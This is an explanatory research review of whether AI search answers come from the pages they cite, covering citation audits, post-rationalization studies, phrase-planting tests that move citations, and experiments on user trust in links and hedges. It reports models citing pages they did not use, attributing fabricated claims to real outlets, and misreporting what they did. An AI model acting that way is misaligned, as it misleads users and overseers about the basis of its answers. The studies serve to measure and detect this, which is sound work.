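These two audits used different questions and methods, so they don't show that support got worse between spring and autumn. Trending searches are often simple, while the health questions averaged 44 words and many were complex. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the summary cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for it in the pages cited for each statement. In the earlier audit, health had the best support of any subject, at 95%, though only 74 of the summaries were about health. Neither audit gives a general error rate for AI search.

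### Sentences with partial support

Audits also differ in how they count partial support. In Anthropic's Shannon example, the attached excerpt gives his birth date but not his birthplace. An audit that checks each fact separately would record one success and one failure if the rest of the page didn't mention his birthplace either. An audit that checks sentences would have to mark the whole sentence as supported or unsupported.

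This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose that the cited pages support each fact with a probability of 0.89, independently of the others. The chance that they support all three facts in a sentence is

$$0.89^3 \approx 0.70$$

The same answers would then have errors in 11% of their facts and 30% of their sentences. In practice, unsupported facts tend to cluster in the same answers. Even so, Xu and colleagues found support for every fact in only 42% of the summaries they checked.

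Labeling a citation "supported" or "unsupported" also tells a reader little about how useful it is. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people rate citations from 1 to 5 in answers by four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The raters gave the highest score to 62% of the statements and the lowest to 10%. The remaining 28% fell in between, often because a citation was useful but incomplete, or because a better page was available. In one of the paper's examples, a statement about inertia is cited to a science fiction film script. The script supports the statement, but a physics textbook would be a much better source.

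Search can't eliminate this problem, because a model often combines facts from several pages, or from a page and its own memory, in one sentence. A reader who finds the first fact on the page may wrongly assume that the rest is there too.

### Pages that are wrong

A citation can pass all of these checks and still lead to a false claim, because the page itself may be wrong. Search can introduce such errors when false pages outnumber reliable ones. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from banned Russian media.

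The best recent test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), gives a fairly favorable picture. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

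A fake source can lead a chatbot to cite a real publication for something it never published. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

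Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to correct a false story than when it corrected one. The sites may have caused these failures, but the same pattern would appear if few reliable pages covered those stories.

NewsGuard also runs regular audits, which suggest some progress. Chatbots repeated false claims in about 35% of answers in August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and in just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each audit uses false claims circulating at the time, so part of the drop may come from the different claims tested.

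A chatbot can give misinformation even when an accurate page is available, because it may not find that page or may give more weight to others. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published articles about them.

News audits can also count citation errors together with other faults. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only bias or choice of sources.

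Agnoli and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between how well the cited pages supported a health summary from Google's model and how well the summary met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Summaries with no citations scored about as well on those criteria as summaries with citations. One possible explanation, which the researchers couldn't test with their data, is that the model wrote much of the advice from its training and found pages to cite afterwards.

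## Does a supporting citation show that the answer came from that page?

A page can support a claim without being its source. A model may write the claim from memory and then link to a page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their tests on small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. Most of the models cited pages for those claims about as often as for claims taken from the pages.

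### What a faithful citation predicts

In an example by Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One document in its context states this fact, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that answered from its training might cite either document, because both mention Berlin, but a reader would notice a problem only if it cited the one about nightlife.

A citation is faithful if the document influenced the claim as well as supporting it. In that case, changing the relevant fact in the document should make the model change its claim or rely on something else, and adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation. Researchers have since tested both predictions.

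Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. The answer can't have come from those pages, however well they support it. A chatbot that searches first has the pages in its context when it writes, so its answer may come from the pages it cites, but nothing in the process guarantees that.

### Replacing a fact in the retrieved pages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the first prediction with a method called counterfactual value substitution. Suppose a model has five passages about Claude Shannon in its context and answers that he was born in 1916. The researchers replace 1916 with a false year, such as 1940, throughout the passages and their titles, and ask the question again. If the model now answers 1940, it took the year from the passages. If it still answers 1916, it used its memory, because that year no longer appears in its context.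 The researchers exclude questions that contain the value and discard answers that don't clearly give one value or the other.

They put 800 factual questions to each of six open models, which gave 417 to 498 usable claims per model.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
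| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often ignored the instruction to cite. In the other four, a citation was almost no indication of whether the model had used the passages. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, for example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that it began in 1037 and cited two passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1866. When asked about the first iPhone, the same model took a false date, June 29, 1967, from the edited passages and cited them.

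Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, probably because they store more knowledge. Llama relied on memory about twice as often as a Qwen model of nearly the same size, so a rate measured on one model can't be applied to another.

### What the substitution rates measure

The rates depend heavily on how far the false year is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B kept its memorized answer in 4.6% of cases when the gap was two to five years, 8.2% at the standard gap of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For the 14-billion-weight model, the rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 is reasonable, so the larger gaps partly measure how well a model recognizes implausible claims. The smallest gap gives the best estimate of how often a model ignores a plausible page.

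The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, also detected many of the edits. When the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, its answer repeated the date but added that it might be an error. Such warnings appeared in 140 of its answers, a quarter of its records, and in no more than five from any other model. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Leading chatbots are much larger and probably detect such edits more often, so these results are a poor guide to how they would behave.

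Small flaws in the method can also change the results substantially. In an earlier version, the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The test covers only numbers, mostly dates. Nobody knows whether names or explanations would give similar results.

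Deciding what it means for a claim to come from a page is harder. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of 425 values without any passages, yet for 191 of those it followed the edited passages when they gave a different value. Value substitution counts these 191 claims as coming from the passages, even though the model would have given the same answers without them. Under a stricter rule, by which a claim comes from a page only if the model needed the page to make it, about half of the model's claims would fail. The share of answers for which the search was unnecessary is therefore much larger than the 8.2%.

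### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, added it to a document that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document came from outside the search results, and 57% of the time when it was a search result the model had identified as relevant but had not cited. They did not measure how often the model would have cited these documents without the added phrase.

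In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added this control and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a passage about a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television passage, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

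The model answered from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation. For each claim, the researchers chose the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited. They then ran the model again, found the sentence that best matched the original claim, and recorded whether it cited the altered passage.

| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
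|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

On two of the three Wikipedia sets, about one citation in seven moved. The planted words caused these moves, because without them the prompt would have been unchanged and the model would have repeated its original citation. The comparison with the original prompt matters more when researchers plant words in a passage that the answer already cites for something else. The model had cited all of these passages before the planting and still cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so these high rates don't show that the planted words attracted the citations.

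Planting and value substitution reveal different failures. In the Joker example, the model may well have learned Ledger's role from the passage about him and then cited the wrong passage, so one in seven is not the share of answers that came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the altered one, because that passage does contain words from the claim. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

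Training a model to search does not seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the original model, and R-Search did slightly worse, by 3.0 percentage points on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. An agent loses no reward when it cites the wrong passage, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, and the agents might cite more faithfully when they run their own searches.

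*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) provides related evidence from a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Selvam and Ghosh saved records of the model's real web searches and picked out pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They prepared two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with each version. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer, although the answers stated the shared facts about equally often. The change had no clear effect on whether the model cited the page at all. Even when the pages stayed the same, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed when the model wrote the answer again. The study measured which pages the model cited, not which ones it relied on. But unless the model also relied on different pages each time, a citation that depends on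 layout or chance is a poor record of where a fact came from.

### How a model decides to add a citation

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to find out what makes it add a citation. The model processed each question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated document of the same form. Just after the answer, the researchers compared the model's preference for an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, with its preference for a full stop. They then patched internal states from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference each copied state restored:

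$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here $d$ is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. A score of 1 means the copied state fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

Swapping the model's state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. The question was the same in both runs, so that state could differ only because of the document before it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model's early layers detect that the same name appears in the document and the question. Many components in the middle layers then add to this signal, and later layers turn it into a citation. Disrupting one component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the effect, but no single component could reliably produce a citation.

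If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, its state at the answer should have strongly influenced whether it cited. That state was not among the most influential, so the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside answering. When the researchers made the components that favored citing 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of its missing citations and its answers barely changed, which is also consistent with a separate process.

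The experiment can't show that the model only matches names, because the unrelated documents were about different subjects. A model that checked a document's full meaning would also have treated the two kinds of document differently. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have been a better test. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, and they tested only one small model, giving it one document at a time.

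### Why checking support does not reveal the source

The audits in the previous section compared claims with the pages cited for them. Such checks can find false or unsupported citations, but they can't identify post-rationalization, because a page supports a claim equally well whether or not the model used it.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support from a cited page identifies claims that came from memory. They measured support with a standard checker, a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Across the six models, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance, and three other checkers did little better. The researchers attribute this to the models choosing pages that agree with what they have already written.

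That explanation doesn't fit one of their own tests, in which the checker read only the cited passage and had an AUROC of 0.532 on claims by Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so the cited passage didn't support the value in any of the 35 claims from memory, and a careful reader could have caught them all. The result therefore shows a separate weakness, which is that the checker was bad at noticing when a passage didn't support a number. In ordinary use, where the page agrees with the claim, even a perfect checker would find no mismatch.

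### Comparing probabilities with and without the pages

A better method measures how much the pages changed the model's prediction. The researcher computes the probability of a value $v$, such as "1916", with the passages in the context and again without them:

$$\Delta = \log P(v \mid \text{question, passages}) - \log P(v \mid \text{question})$$

In a made-up example, a model gives Shannon's birth year a probability of 0.95 without any passages and 0.99 with them, so $\Delta$ is only 0.04. In another, the probability of a little-known local politician's birth year rises from 0.02 to 0.97, so $\Delta$ is 3.9 and the model almost certainly needed the page.

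Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims. The best ones compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and their AUROC averaged 0.79 over the six models. Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, because most of the words reveal little about where the date came from. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were generally useless, because once a page with the answer is in the context, the model gives about the same probability to a date it learned in training as to one it got from the page. The researchers did not test hidden-state probes, which might detect a difference that these probabilities miss.

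The 0.79 also overstates the detector's performance, because the detector was told which number to examine. When it had to consider every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. More fundamentally, the comparison measures what the model knew, not what it used. Among values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, the AUROC was 0.65. A reader would most need the detector for those claims, since a model can't answer from memory if it doesn't know the answer.

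### Removing parts of the context

Researchers have also tried to find the source of an answer by deleting text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the context and measure how likely the model still is to give its original answer. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(m)}{1-f(m)} \approx b + \sum_{j} w_j m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ stays in the context and 0 if it is removed, $f(m)$ is the probability of the original answer, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates a related method, which deletes each part of the context in turn, and can save computation by substituting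 a smaller model for the one being studied.

When Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on claims by Qwen2.5-7B, it was little better than chance at identifying those that came from memory (its AUROC was 0.507, and chance is 0.5). Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected that if a model answered from memory, ContextCite would not attribute the answer to any part of the context.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* helps explain why. Its researchers trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, so they knew which passages each model had learned. After this training, ContextCite and two other methods based on the answer's probability gave lower scores to passages in the context and ranked them differently. The model can often give the same answer when a passage is deleted from the context, because it learned the content in training. A low score may therefore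 mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that it supports the answer but the model had already learned its content. A system that discards low-scoring passages could remove the evidence a reader needs.

These methods can still help when the model didn't already know the answer. For example, they can find the sentence a model misread when it made a false claim.

### Most warnings would be false alarms

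Even a fairly good detector would give many false warnings, because most claims do come from the pages. Suppose that 10% of claims come from memory, and that a detector catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. In 1,000 claims, it would correctly flag 80 of the 100 from memory and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged claim came from memory is

$$P(\text{memory}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.1}{0.8\times 0.1 + 0.2\times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

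More than two thirds of this hypothetical detector's warnings would be wrong. Its AUROC is 0.80, about the same as that of the best methods Abbas and colleagues tested. In their experiments, no more than 45% of flags were right for any model.

Whether such warnings are worth giving depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a claim from memory is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when more than $1/(1+c)$ of flags are correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which none of the real detectors reached. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and the imaginary detector would be useful. At that ratio, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for the other five models.

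### When the source matters to a reader

A reliable article is enough to confirm Shannon's birth date, even if the model's answer came from training. Worledge and colleagues likewise consider support sufficient for answering questions and checking facts. They argue that an answer's origin matters for other purposes, such as paying authors whose work contributed to it, or checking that a model no longer relies on data that someone has asked a company to delete. A developer who wants to correct an error also needs to know whether it came from the model's training or from a page.

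Whether an answer came from training or from a search can matter to an ordinary reader when pages disagree. Suppose a model learned the name of a company's former chief executive in training, and a search returns four recent pages with the new name and one old page with the former name. If the model gives the former name and cites the old page, the reader will find that the page supports the claim. But the model chose that page because it matched the answer, so the page is much weaker evidence than one chosen without regard to the answer. The reader also never sees the four pages that would have corrected the mistake.

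Memory can also influence which pages a model opens. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches, such as the US securities regulator's site. These addresses failed more often than those found by searching, though going straight to an official source is often sensible. A page that a model opened from memory may still be the true source of a claim, but it isn't evidence that the model searched widely.

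Where the claims came from also affects what a reader can infer from checking only a few links. If the model took the checked claims from the cited pages, finding that they match is some evidence that it reads its sources accurately. If it wrote familiar facts from memory and found matching pages afterwards, the same checks are weaker evidence that its claims on recent or obscure subjects are accurate, because there it has to rely on the pages. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where a reader may not understand a source well enough to judge whether it supports the answer, and so has to trust that the model used it properly.

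## What do people infer from confident wording and from links?

People tend to take confident wording, long explanations and links as signs that an answer is right. In experiments, each raised people's trust without making the answers more accurate. In ordinary use, people rarely open the links. Hedged wording lowers trust, which helps only if the chatbot hedges mainly on wrong answers.

### People miss much of what the model's probabilities reveal

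*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from the explanation that comes with it. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

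| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were not much better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. The models' probabilities contained useful information about this, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

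People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a more reliable chatbot would expect better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' probabilities were a much better guide on the same questions.

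When participants answered the exam questions after seeing the model's answers, they chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes similar results from experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania. More than half of their participants chose to consult ChatGPT, and participants tended to accept its answers even when those answers were wrong.

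### Longer and chattier answers seem more credible

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people explanations that varied in certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and in length. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

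People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The evidence for this was strong, with the data 25 times as likely if long explanations raise confidence more than short ones as if length makes no difference. Longer explanations didn't help people spot mistakes. The AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, where 0.5 is chance. A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the length of an explanation is no reason to believe the answer.

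Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that people who don't know a subject may be especially susceptible to such features because they are worse at judging other people's expertise. They also note that people judge someone's confidence partly by how quickly they respond. This habit could mislead chatbot users, since a delay may only mean the model is searching, reasoning or running on a busy server.

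A conversational manner can also make false information more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt and received incorrect information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, but McVerry gives no effect sizes. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more trusting of both.

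Not every kind of friendliness has this effect. In an experiment with a difficult quiz, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that users were less susceptible to an AI's false statements when the AI was polite (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*).

### Links raise trust even when some are broken

In the largest of these experiments, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of links. They recruited 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024 and showed them Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same text, but its presentation varied by group. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the average of the five ratings was their trust score. They also rated how willing they were to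 share the answer with a friend.

| Presentation | Change in trust, compared with a plain AI answer | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With links to sources | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| With uncertain claims highlighted | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| As an ordinary search result, not written by AI | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |

Links clearly increased trust, but only by about 1.5% of the scale's range. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology.

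Li and Aral also tested whether people would notice a bad link. They replaced one link in seven of the nine answers and showed participants in the links group some of these altered answers. Trust was 0.021 points lower for the altered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a single bad link probably lowers trust by 0.05 points at most. An invented figure for how many other users had found the answers helpful had ten times the effect, with trust 0.213 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

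The result applies mainly to broken links, which Li and Aral used in five of the seven answers. In the other two, the replacement link led to a real but irrelevant page. The estimated effect for those two answers was close to zero, but the margin of error ranged from a loss of about 0.14 points to a gain of about 0.12, so people may well react to irrelevant pages. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if every link were bad.

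One of the answers was already wrong when the researchers collected it from Google. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly increased trust in this answer too.

### Few people open the links

A reader usually has to open a link to notice that it is bad. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 searches, and about 18% of those produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. They clicked a link in the summary in only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary, according to *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* on the blog Pixel Envy.

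The same people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when the page had a summary and in 15% when it did not. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because they appear more often for some kinds of searches than for others. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in late 2024, 49% of questions produced an AI summary, but only 4% of searches for a particular website did. People looking for a particular website almost always click on a result, which raises the click rate for pages without a summary. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison, but it covers only Google's summaries, and people may open a chatbot's links more or less often.

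People check more often when checking is easy and prominent. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button for verifying the health information, and nearly half of them used it. A small icon with a warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust. Only participants who clicked a verification button trusted the chatbot less, and some of those who chose to click may already have had doubts. The researchers also tested a version that required a click to continue, which would avoid this problem, but McVerry does not report its results separately.

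### Do people take a link to mean that the model searched?

Neither Li and Aral nor Steyvers and colleagues asked participants whether they thought the model had looked an answer up or recalled it. Links may increase trust because people assume the model read the pages before answering, because they assume only that the pages agree with the answer, or because links make the answer look well researched. A trust rating can't show which of these explanations is right.

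Two of Li and Aral's other comparisons suggest that a general statement about the source has little effect on trust. In the first, participants who believed the text was an ordinary search result trusted it only 0.043 points more than those who believed an AI had written it, and this difference failed one of the researchers' statistical checks. In the second, the researchers told participants that Google's system supports its output with high-quality web results, and this had no effect on average trust. But the same explanation also listed the system's weaknesses, so the good and bad points may have canceled out.

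A more direct experiment would show people answers that vary in tone and in whether they include links, ask whether the chatbot had searched for each one, and compare their replies with the search log. Without such evidence, it is unclear how many people mistake a confident answer for one the model looked up.

### Hedges help when they track errors

If confident wording leads people to trust wrong answers, an obvious remedy is to make chatbots express doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure".

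In that experiment, however, the researchers varied the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so hedges gave no indication of whether an answer was right. They then simulated a chatbot that hedges appropriately by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's token probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently reliable. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get good results, although they report that other cut-offs made little difference.

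Hedges can mislead readers when they don't match a chatbot's errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, gets 70 right, and hedges 25. If its hedges track its errors, they might fall on 18 wrong answers and 7 right ones, so 28% of the hedged answers and 84% of the others would be right. Suppose a reader learns to trust the two groups at those rates. If the chatbot instead hedged at random, both groups would be right about 70% of the time, and the same reader would trust the hedged answers far too little and the others too much.

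| The reader's response | Average trust | Reader's Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows hedges that track errors | 70% | 0.15 |
| Ignores hedges and trusts every answer at 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Follows random hedges | 70% | 0.27 |

Informative hedges improve the reader's judgments, while random ones make them worse than if the reader had ignored the hedges. A reader who checks only the 25 hedged answers would find 18 of the 30 errors if the hedges were informative, but only seven or eight if they were random. As earlier sections described, models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to their errors, so telling a chatbot to sound less sure could produce hedges closer to the random kind.

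Average trust is the same in all three rows, so a study that measures only average trust can't show whether hedges help. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain claims lowered trust by 0.157 points. They used orange for claims that conflicted with online evidence and green for claims with valid references, so some loss of trust may have been justified. But people rated whole answers, so the ratings don't show whether they became more doubtful about the right claims.

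Li and Aral's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low, because no group saw green highlighting alone. Participants saw either both colors or only orange, and trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange. Green highlighting by itself might have increased trust. The colors also represented evidence that the researchers had found online, not the model's own confidence, so we can learn little from the result about how people respond when a model reports its confidence.

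According to research that Steyvers and Peters review, people prefer answers without hedges, so developers may have little incentive to add honest ones. They also describe how Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rewarded a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener, which made its expressed confidence a better guide to which of its answers were right.

Even an accurate hedge may not lead to a better decision if the reader has no other source to check. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model was right on only 39% of the exam questions where participants rejected its answer, compared with about half overall, so they had some reason to reject it. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

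## How can a user check whether the model searched and whether the answer holds?

To find out whether a chatbot searched, a user can look for the record its software keeps of each search. To find out whether the answer is right, the user has to open the linked pages, check their dates and consult a source outside the conversation. The model's own account can't replace either check, because models often misreport what they did.

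Suppose a user asks a chatbot in December 2026 who runs Apple, and it replies "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" with no sign of doubt. The answer is out of date because John Ternus took over from Cook on September 1.

Chatbots have made this kind of mistake about better-known offices. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" when journalists asked who the pope was, although Leo XIV had already replaced him. DW, a German broadcaster in the same audit, got an answer naming Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office.

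### What the apps show

The details below come from the companies' help pages of August to October 2026, and these displays change often.

ChatGPT may search automatically, or a user can select Search from the tools menu. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, answers that use search "may include citations". A Sources button, when available, opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* shows a version of the app that instead puts "View sources" inside a three-dot menu, where it is harder to find.

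Claude shows an indicator while it searches, and Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* says that every response that uses search includes citations. Users can turn search on or off from the "+" menu, but a newer version of the app has no such switch. Gemini has a Sources button that opens a side panel of links. A missing button means only that the app provided no links for that response, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*.

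A link to a web page is therefore good evidence that the chatbot's software looked something up, but a missing link is ambiguous. ChatGPT may have searched without citing anything, or the model may be using a page it fetched earlier in the conversation or a file the user uploaded. If the user had uploaded a 2025 report on Apple, the model could have taken Cook's name from it without searching. Gemini may link to uploaded files, or to emails and documents in a connected Google account, so users should check that a link leads to the web.

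Saved memories, which are notes the app keeps from earlier conversations, can also affect an answer. In OpenAI's example, a vegan user in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". If the app had saved a note about a letter to "Tim Cook, Apple's CEO", the old name might get into the search query and bring back older pages.

Even a visible link may not be a source the model used for its answer. In 2024, the Gemini app had a button that checked a finished answer against Google Search and added links to similar content. Google warned that such a link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

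### What developers can see

Developers who build their own products on these models get a more detailed record. OpenAI's *Web search* and the equivalent manuals from Anthropic and Google described the following records in October and November 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a search | An entry for each search and, with reasoning models, for each page opened or searched | An entry for each search, and a count of searches | An entry for the search |
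| Search queries | Usually included | Included | Included |
| Pages found | Full list of addresses, if the developer requests it | Address, title and date of last update | Cited pages only |
| Links in the answer | Each tied to a range of characters | Each tied to a passage, with a short excerpt from the page | Each tied to a range of characters |

Google also documents another format for Gemini, which lists the web sources separately and can tie one sentence to several of them.

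The provider's software creates these entries when a search runs, so they are much better evidence than a sentence in the answer saying that the model searched. An entry with the query "Apple CEO" would show that the model requested a search, but not that Cook's name came from the results, because a model can write a name from memory and then cite a page that gives the same name.

The search may also have failed. When a Claude search hits an error, Anthropic's servers still mark the overall response as successful and put the error message inside it. A search that finds nothing returns an empty list. A developer therefore has to check the results as well as the query.

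A successful search may still return old text. OpenAI lets developers limit its search tool to stored results instead of live pages, so a search in December could return a copy of Apple's website from before the handover.

A missing search entry is less ambiguous in a log than in an app, but the model may still have searched. Anthropic lets developers leave out search entries when a program written by the model has already processed the results. A log of a single reply also won't show a search from earlier in the conversation.

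### How much a search record says about accuracy

Whether the model searched can matter a great deal for a question like the one about Apple. In Kale's test on recent facts, no model got a question right without searching. GPT-5-mini searched on 252 of the 288 questions and, judging by its reported accuracy, got about 197 of those right, or 78%. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 262 and, by the same calculation, got about 175 right, or 67%.

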